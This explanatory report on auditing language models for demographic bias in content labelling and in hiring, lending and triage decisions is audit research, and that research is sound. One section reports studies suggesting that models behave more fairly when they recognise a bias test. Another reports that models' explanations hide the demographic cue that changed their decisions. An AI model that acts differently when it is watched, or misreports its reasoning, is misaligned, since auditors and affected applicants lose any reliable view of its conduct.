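The overall rate is the sum of the other three divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels would score 52.6%, so the smallest Llama did barely better than chance. Bigger models helped, but with diminishing returns, and moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family removed only 5 points.

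The error rates probably overstate how far the models' estimates were from the human ones. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even if the estimated difference hardly changes, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, and those matter most in an audit of contested content.

Their result on deliberate manipulation is more worrying for an auditor who relies on a supplier's figures. When the human labels showed a difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt hid it in 98.1% of cases. When the labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. With only the seven best models, these figures were still 68.1% and 69.7%. A supplier could therefore try a few dozen combinations and publish only the results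 of one that shows no gap. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the combinations in advance and reporting all their results.

### Another prompt

Copying the annotators' instructions into the prompt can fix a gap caused by mismatched definitions. Other prompt changes seem to matter less. In *AltRA-Test*, models passed in 37.3% of pairings with a plain instruction and in 41.3% with a majority vote over three prompt styles. An automatic method for improving prompts did not raise pass rates overall.

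Persona prompting is a more ambitious change, in which the model is told to answer as a member of a given demographic group. It seems to offer group B's labels without the cost of recruiting group B. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested it on five tasks, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The study tried every combination of the annotators' recorded attributes, from one attribute to all of them, and averaged the results over three wordings. For the tasks in the table below, it measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

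| Task | Model | Attributes in the prompt | Agreement without a persona | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mistral 7B | LGBTQ status and politics | 0.276 | 0.323 |
| Offensiveness | Qwen2.5 7B | Race | 0.205 | 0.256 |
| Offensiveness | Gemma 3 12B | Age | 0.248 | 0.152 |
| Politeness | Llama 3.2 3B | Race | 0.349 | 0.252 |
| Politeness | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Race | 0.244 | 0.101 |

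Personas helped four of the five models on toxicity, but four of the five did best on politeness with no persona. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best and that the full set never does.

The comparison with the full set is uneven, though, because the researchers compared the best prompt of each size. The toxicity data record eight attributes, which allow 8 prompts with one attribute, 28 with two, 56 with three and 70 with four, but only one with all eight. Luck alone would make prompts with four attributes look best, so the peak at one to three is probably real on that task, but the gains are somewhat inflated. There were exceptions on other tasks. DeepSeek's best sentiment prompt had five attributes, and Llama gained on attributing emotions only with four or five. The politeness result is firmer, because the five attributes in its data give personas 31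 chances to beat the plain prompt, and for four models none of them did.

An auditor can't tell in advance which attributes will help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked attributes by how strongly they predicted the human labels, and compared that ranking with how well each attribute worked in a prompt. They found no statistically significant correlation for any of the 25 pairings of model and task. But each correlation used only five to nine attributes, so the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

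Occhipinti and colleagues found that a persona made almost no difference to instruction-tuned models on average across all groups. Broken down by group, it brought the models' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and moved them further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The largest loss for a single attribute was for Black annotators on offensiveness, where the similarity score fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one point further from the group's own on a five-point scale. For Black women, the score fell by 0.087.

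Much of this happens because personas exaggerate group differences. On the five-point scale, Black annotators rated comments about 0.21 points more offensive than annotators in general did, but telling a model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.32 points. Women's ratings were within about 0.01 points of the average, but a female persona raised the model's ratings by 0.16. For politeness, Asian annotators' ratings were 0.11 points below average, but an Asian persona raised the models' ratings by 0.12.

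A persona can also improve agreement for the wrong reason. Without one, the models rated the politeness of emails at about 2.5, while people rated it at 3.3. Most personas raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general, but only 5 of the 11 moved the ratings in the direction that the named group actually differs. An auditor who checked only whether agreement rose would have wrongly concluded that the personas captured how the groups differ.

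Instruction tuning seems to cause the uneven effect, because personas helped every group when Occhipinti and colleagues used the same models without it. Using untuned models isn't a practical fix, because they started so far from every group, by 0.077 on the similarity score, that personas didn't make up the difference. The study covers three English tasks and open-weight models, so a leading commercial model might do better. To find out, the forum's auditor would need labels from the groups that the persona imitates, and an organisation that has those labels needs the persona less. Occhipinti and colleagues say that demographic prompting shouldn't replace recruiting annotators from the groups of interest.

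### New labels

If the forum recruits more readers from group B and uses their labels only to measure the model, the measured gap may change, but the software will delete the same posts. To change what the software deletes, the forum has to use the labels to choose a model, a prompt or a cutoff, or to train a classifier.

The cost of labelling depends on what the labels are for. *AltRA-Test* needs about 100 texts with at least three labels each from every group tested, so two groups would need 600 labels. At 30 seconds a label and the $12 an hour that Pei and Jurgens paid, that is five hours and $60 before fees. Detecting the one-point gap in wrongful deletions takes about 3,800 rule-abiding posts from each group of authors. Three labels per post makes 22,800 labels, which would take 190 hours and cost about $2,300. Both amounts are small for an organisation that deletes thousands of posts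 a month, although finding annotators from a small group may be harder than paying them.

Adding people from group B and then taking a majority vote would waste most of this money, so the organisation should keep each group's labels separate. It can also ask the model for a distribution (the share of each group that would choose each label) instead of a single answer. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated a comment about abortion laws, and both groups averaged 2.5 on the five-point scale. The men all chose 2 or 3, while two of the women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. A model that answered 2.5 would match both averages but wouldn't show that one woman found the comment very offensive.

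Predicting a distribution also lets the forum's owners choose an explicit rule for deleting posts, a choice that is hidden in the training data when the labels are yes-or-no. Suppose group A makes up 90% of readers and group B 10%, and a model predicts that 20% of A and 60% of B would call a post abusive. Then 24% of all readers would object. The post would stay up under a rule that deletes posts when half of all readers object, but not under one that deletes them when half of any group objects.

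By default, current chat models aren't good at reproducing the spread of annotators' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probability over the five ratings, from 0 for a single rating to 1 for an even spread. The average was 0.919 before instruction tuning and 0.274 after it, so a tuned model behaves like one confident annotator. One way to restore the spread is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label instead of the majority label, and Wulczyn and colleagues' classifiers lost no accuracy when trained this way.

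An auditor can use the stricter version of *AltRA-Test* to check whether a model understates real disagreement, because it also fails a model for raising the panel's agreement too much. This version needs far more texts than the ordinary one. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as a human annotator passed it 36% of the time with 200 texts and 52% with 300.

### Correcting the totals with a human sample

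A social scientist who wants to know how often two groups of authors write toxic posts doesn't need every label to be right. The scientist can have the model label all the posts, have people check a random sample, and use the sample to correct the total. With 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", the formula is:

corrected rate = average model label on all posts + average of (human label − model label) on the checked posts

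The second term estimates the model's average error and removes it. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the same year, Egami and colleagues published design-based supervised learning, a related method for social scientists who use model labels in a regression.

Suppose the model calls 30% of group B's posts toxic and 20% of group A's, and people check 500 posts from each group:

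| | Group B | Group A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate on all posts | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Checked posts that the model calls toxic | 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | |
| Checked posts that people call toxic | 110 of 500 | 95 of 500 | |
| Average human minus model | −8 points | −1 point | |
| Corrected rate | 22% | 19% | 3 points |

Most of the apparent gap came from the model. The correction reveals this only because it is calculated separately for each group. If the scientist had pooled the two samples, the correction would have lowered both rates by 4.5 points, to 25.5% and 15.5%, and left the gap at 10 points.

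The 3-point gap is also uncertain. The margin depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the differences between human and model labels. A spread of 0.4 means that the person and the model disagree about roughly one post in six. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.4²/500 + 0.4²/500) = 0.05

or 5 points either way, so the true gap could be anything from 2 points in group A's disfavour to 8 points in group B's. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,400 checked posts per group. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If ten people each checked 50 of a group's posts, with a separate ten for the other group, and each person's results had a correlation of 0.05, the margin would be about 9 points.

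In this example, the model doesn't help. If the scientist used only the 1,000 human labels, the margin would also be 5 points, because the spread of those labels is about 0.4. The model helps only if it is accurate enough to bring the spread of the differences below 0.4. If it disagreed with people on 4% of posts, the spread would be 0.2, the margin would fall to 2.5 points, and a 3-point gap would be distinguishable from zero.

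The experiments by Baumann and colleagues fit this arithmetic. With 100 human labels and no model, tests found a difference that wasn't there about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised this to 30–40%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false alarms to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. So a gap that is no longer significant after correction may still be real.

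The auditor must either draw the sample at random or know each post's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. If the auditor checks only the posts on which the model was unsure and does not weight the results, the correction will be wrong because it applies those posts' error rate to the whole collection.

A corrected total doesn't help individual authors, because a better estimate of how many posts the forum's software wrongly deleted won't restore any of them. The forum can use the method to measure its gap, and researchers can use it for their findings, but the forum still has to change the model, the prompt or the cutoff, or have people review deletions.

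The correction also doesn't remove the checkers' bias, because it moves the total towards their labels, biased or not. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, a note about the dialect lowered the share of tweets in African American English that workers called offensive to anyone by about 9 percentage points. If two auditors corrected the same model on the same tweets, one with workers who had read the note and one with workers who hadn't, their totals would differ by about that much. An auditor can at least expose the problem by having people from both groups check the same sample and publishing a corrected rate for each group.

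## Auditing decisions about people

People can seldom check a model's score for a job applicant the way they can check whether a post is toxic, because employers don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, and a recruiter's own rating may be biased. Auditors therefore compare how often each demographic group gets an outcome such as an interview, a loan or an urgent appointment. A gap in outcomes can depend on the test materials (the applications, the names on them and the job description), just as a gap in agreement depends on the texts and annotators in an evaluation dataset.

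### Why unequal outcomes aren't enough

The simplest check is to compare selection rates, as New York City's audit law requires. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* with 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 read each applicant's résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and when a 3 was enough, the rates were almost equal.

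The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely, but a larger one wouldn't have shown what caused them. If one group scores higher, the model may favour it, or its members may be better qualified. To separate these explanations, the auditor has to create applicants who differ only in their group.

### The steps of a correspondence audit

Social scientists have tested human employers with made-up applicants for decades. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Gaebler and colleagues adapted this method, the correspondence audit, to language models:

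1. Choose the base applications. They used the 801 real ones.
2. Make several versions of each application that differ only in a demographic cue. They made eight, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and replaced the name, the pronouns and other signs of identity throughout.
3. Check that the model notices the cue. They asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.
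4. Collect a decision on every version, with the same prompt and settings.
5. Compare the versions of the same application, so that differences in qualifications cancel out.

They audited eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. All tended to rate the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and most rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, supplied only the résumé, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

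For yes-or-no decisions, the comparison in the last step uses counts of the pairs in which the two answers differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, matched invented candidates to real US job advertisements and made 24,024 pairs, identical except that one name was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, which add nothing to the gap. It called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two counts. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide into about 698 each, give or take 40, so chance is a very poor explanation.

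The share of split pairs also determines how large an audit has to be. If 5.8% of pairs split, as here, the auditor needs about 4,500 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap.

A model can pass a correspondence audit and still disadvantage a group. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before scoring, all eight versions of an application get the same score, but the tool may still reject more women because it marks down career breaks. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact.

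Credentials can have a similar effect. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on ten kinds of decision. Swapping a name changed 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits such as substituting a synonym changed roughly 5%. Varying the prestige of a credential or source changed 5.8% of decisions overall and 10.9% in hiring. If one group more often attends prestigious universities, a model that overrates prestige will favour that group, and swapping names will not reveal it.

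### Can the format reverse a gap?

Audits of models' hiring decisions have found both favouritism towards women and ethnic minorities and discrimination against them, sometimes in the same model. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the audit explains much of this disagreement. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, modelled on crowdfunding appeals, and gave them names associated with four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several requests.

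When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 behind, although the Hispanic gap could be zero. Black claimants had neither an advantage nor a penalty. These effects are small, since 0.067 positions is equivalent to one place lower in about one list out of 15. But the direction changed for Asian claimants, so auditors who used only ratings would have reached the opposite conclusion about them from auditors who used only rankings.

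Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage, where discrimination has legal consequences. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). For each domain, they used 12 invented profiles and paired each with the same 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in lists of four, with ties allowed.

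Each of the main ranking lists contained four profiles of different quality, so no single list looked like a test of race. Across the lists, every racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, which let the researchers estimate a racial gap.

They planned 36 comparisons: in each domain and format, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. These are the results for Black and White names in hiring, where a positive number favours Black names:

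| Format | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the hiring gap between Black and White names differs between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

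The ratings contain a hint of a real effect. Black names raised ratings by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending (+0.016 to +0.074), and the lending result would be significant on its own. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take this as a small, consistent advantage. It would be very small, equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in 21. It may also depend on whether the models reason before rating, which was switched off in most of the tests. When two models did reason first, their gap in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

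### What the null result excludes

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a gap that existed. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings and running their analysis on the altered data:

| Planted gap | Gap the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
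| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found gaps of 0.25 or more, but it couldn't distinguish the two smaller gaps from zero. Those smaller gaps are about the size of the effects in dispute.

They therefore added an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. The margin for hiring ratings was Lukk's 0.090 points, and the data ruled out any gap above 0.084. The margin for rankings was Lukk's 0.067 positions, which the first 150 hiring lists were too few to rule out. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 lists, which they disclose, and the 750 together ruled out a gap above 0.052 positions in either direction. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone undetected there.

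The bound of 0.052 applies to Black names, but the margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. The strongest exclusion therefore covers a group for which Lukk found no ranking penalty, and the evidence about Asian names in hiring is much less precise.

It is hard to say that Vohra and Ravikiran refuted Lukk's explanation, for two further reasons. First, earlier side-by-side audits forced models to rank candidates in a strict order, which may partly cause the reversal. Second, when Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, the estimates had the same signs as Lukk's (−0.064 positions for Asian claimants and +0.193 for Black claimants), but both intervals included zero. They suggest that something in the charity materials causes the reversal, which fits these estimates but remains a guess.

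The order of the list affected the rankings at least as much as the names did. Being listed first improved a person's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference between the two could be zero. Order mostly harms individuals rather than groups. If an employer's software put one group first in 35% of lists of four instead of 25%, that group would gain only about 0.01 positions on average. Order matters more when a model compares two people. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that the order of a pair of résumés significantly changed which one the model chose, while names made little or no difference.

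Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake they made. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower under one wording. To save requests, they had shown each application under only some of the names, and the Black names had appeared more often on weaker applications. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording on the gap was −0.01. The same error can occur in any audit that samples combinations of names and applications instead of using all of them.

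An audit can also find no gap because the model hardly distinguishes between applicants at all. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more, and with pairs of equally qualified candidates with different demographic cues. The models were allowed to decline to choose. On equal pairs for software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B declined 96% of the time, which could be mistaken for fairness. But when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked that candidate in only 44% to 50% of pairs, and nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost as often on equal pairs (95%) but picked the better candidate in about 96% of unequal ones, so its even treatment of equal candidates is much stronger evidence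 of fairness.

Some other recent work also finds that names have little effect. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Pavlopoulos with 30,384 evaluations. The experiment included planted effects and equivalence tests, and it found gender and race effects near zero, apart from small ones for some models in some contexts.

### The choice of cue

All of these null results rely largely on names, which are a weak signal. Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues in their 14.8 million prompts: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". The prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary or legal advice rather than decisions about applicants, but correspondence audits rely on the same kinds of cue.

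For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts across prompts. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but only about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. The kind of cue therefore had much more influence than the group it signalled on which prompts produced a different answer.

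The models could have treated the groups unequally despite the correlation of 0.98, because correlation ignores a constant difference, such as a salary suggestion that is always $2,000 lower for Black names. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average outcomes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and some of the disagreements may concern gaps close to zero, but an auditor who uses only one cue can't know whether it agrees with the majority.

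Names rarely departed from the majority, and their average gaps were mostly close to zero. Of the nine combinations for race, dialect departed from the majority in six and conversation history in five. A null result for names, such as Vohra and Ravikiran's, is therefore poor evidence about applicants whose cover letters or interview transcripts reveal their background in other ways.

The models often didn't infer race from the weaker cues. When asked to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of explicitly Black users as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with distinctively Black first names, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues got much higher rates with full applications in which they changed several signs of identity.

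A model doesn't have to identify a group to treat it differently. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Dialect signals race, but it also affects sentence length and vocabulary, and the reading level of a prompt predicted the answer in all nine combinations. A dialect gap puts applicants at a disadvantage whether the model reacted to race or to simpler sentences, but an auditor can't tell which from the gap alone.

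Richer cues add to this ambiguity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 public résumés for six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

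The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions on 300 résumés, using four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models for the ordinary role and in one for the senior role. Male-typed descriptions raised it in all four models for both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Attributing the whole gap to the applicant's gender would have overstated the effect of gender, because an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead and a people manager differently.

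### Gaps in more realistic settings

The strongest evidence of large gaps comes from prompts that resemble an employer's own. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates and always instructed them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The paper reports gaps of up to 12 points overall, and up to 15 for particular combinations of model, added details and wording of the instruction not to discriminate.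 The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The gaps were sensitive to small changes in the instructions. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Praise of diversity in the company text from Meta might explain the direction of the gaps, but removing those phrases left the gaps about the same size.

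The models' stated reasons didn't reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. For 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue, its reasoning never mentioned the cue. An employer who reads a sample of explanations and finds them sensible therefore learns little about bias.

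Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained no company description or quota, and their models were newer, so either difference could explain why they found so little disparity. Testing their five models with the company descriptions would separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the firm, the job and the location but didn't describe the company culture, and most of their models from the same period as Karvonen and Marks's had racial gaps of about one point or less. That suggests the additional context matters, although the candidates and most of the models also differed.

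Gao and colleagues' main finding is that the direction of bias has changed over time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only one of 14 models that favoured White names. Nine of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap. GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini had no clear preference. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Most later models favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to fine-tuning, which they think first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral.

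The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker than the number of models suggests, because only one model represents 2023. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities higher, whereas Gao and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their tasks also differed. Gaebler and colleagues had it rate teachers after summarising a long application, while Gao and colleagues had it make one-word decisions on entry-level jobs at large companies. If the same model can favour different groups in two hiring tasks, a model's age doesn't fully explain which groups it favours.

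Lukk cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names for hiring but assigned them lower salaries. An employer that uses one model for both decisions could favour women when hiring but underpay them.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model responds to obvious fairness tests with special care, equal treatment in an audit that uses such tests doesn't predict how the model will treat ordinary applicants.

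Lukk's allocation task suggests that this happens. In transparent lists, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model split the $10,000 equally in every list that varied race or gender. In disguised lists, the requests also differed in their circumstances, and the typical model split the money equally in 2% of lists that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 in transparent lists to $121 in disguised ones, which is about 5% of an equal share among four claimants. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

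Part of this increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute value of each model's gap, and random variation tends to raise that average. This would affect a model that weighs four different stories more than one that splits money equally, because an equal split doesn't vary.

Lukk gives three possible reasons why the models split equally. They may infer that someone is testing them, they may imitate responses to similar bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical cases equally. Lukk notes that the models seldom split equally when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship, which suggests that the behaviour is specific to race and gender. But the cause of a hardship is arguably relevant to who deserves help, so it isn't a good control.

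Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control. Some of their transparent lists varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked all the applicants equal in 100% of those lists, just as they did when only race varied, so the ties weren't a special response to race. But when asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of list as a fairness or bias test. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models ranked the applicants equal because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise identical. The ties also don't show how the models choose between real applicants, who are never this alike.

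Recognition is hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked a multiple-choice question about the lists' purpose, with a fairness test among the options, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised lists and 74% of similar lists that contained no demographic comparison. When asked the open question, they mentioned fairness for only 2% of the disguised lists. The multiple-choice question had suggested the answer, so an auditor who used it alone would have wrongly concluded that the disguise had failed.

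Auditors who can access a model's internal activations don't need visible cues in the input. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) removed explicit signs of gender or race from the inputs and instead shifted the model's internal representation of the attribute. In simulated trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis, the predictions often depended substantially on the attribute, even where ordinary input tests found little or no bias. An artificial shift may be larger than any a real application would cause, so these results show that a model could use the attribute, but not how often it does.

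### A checklist for auditing decisions

1. Test the deployed prompt, including the company description, any quota such as "top 10%", the model version and whether the model reasons before it answers. Use the deployed decision format and at least one other. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally distinguished between qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions, so a pass-or-fail test may miss small effects.
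2. Start from real applications for the job, with identities removed, and put every name on every application. If that costs too much, give each application the same number of names from each group.
3. Use several cues, chosen from those that applicants' files really contain, such as names, memberships, universities and writing style. Report the gap for each cue separately, because an average can hide two gaps in opposite directions. Ask the model in a separate session which group it infers.
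4. Rotate the order of applicants so that each group appears equally often in each position, and report the advantage of being first. If it is large, the employer should randomise the order in use too.
5. Disguise the comparison by mixing applicants of different quality, and include lists with no demographic difference to measure how often the design produces a false alarm.
6. Plant a gap of the size that the audit plan says would matter. For a two-point gap, change "yes" to "no" for one group in two of every 100 applications before running the analysis, and check that the estimated gap moves by about two points. Also include pairs with a clearly better candidate, to check that the model responds to qualifications.
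7. Publish the confidence interval and the largest gap that the data can't rule out, along with the number of comparisons.
8. Once the system is in use, compare selection rates among real applicants, since identical applications can't reveal the effect of credentials or career breaks. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment screening, recommends using real applicant data, repeating the evaluation after every model update and keeping people in charge of the decisions.
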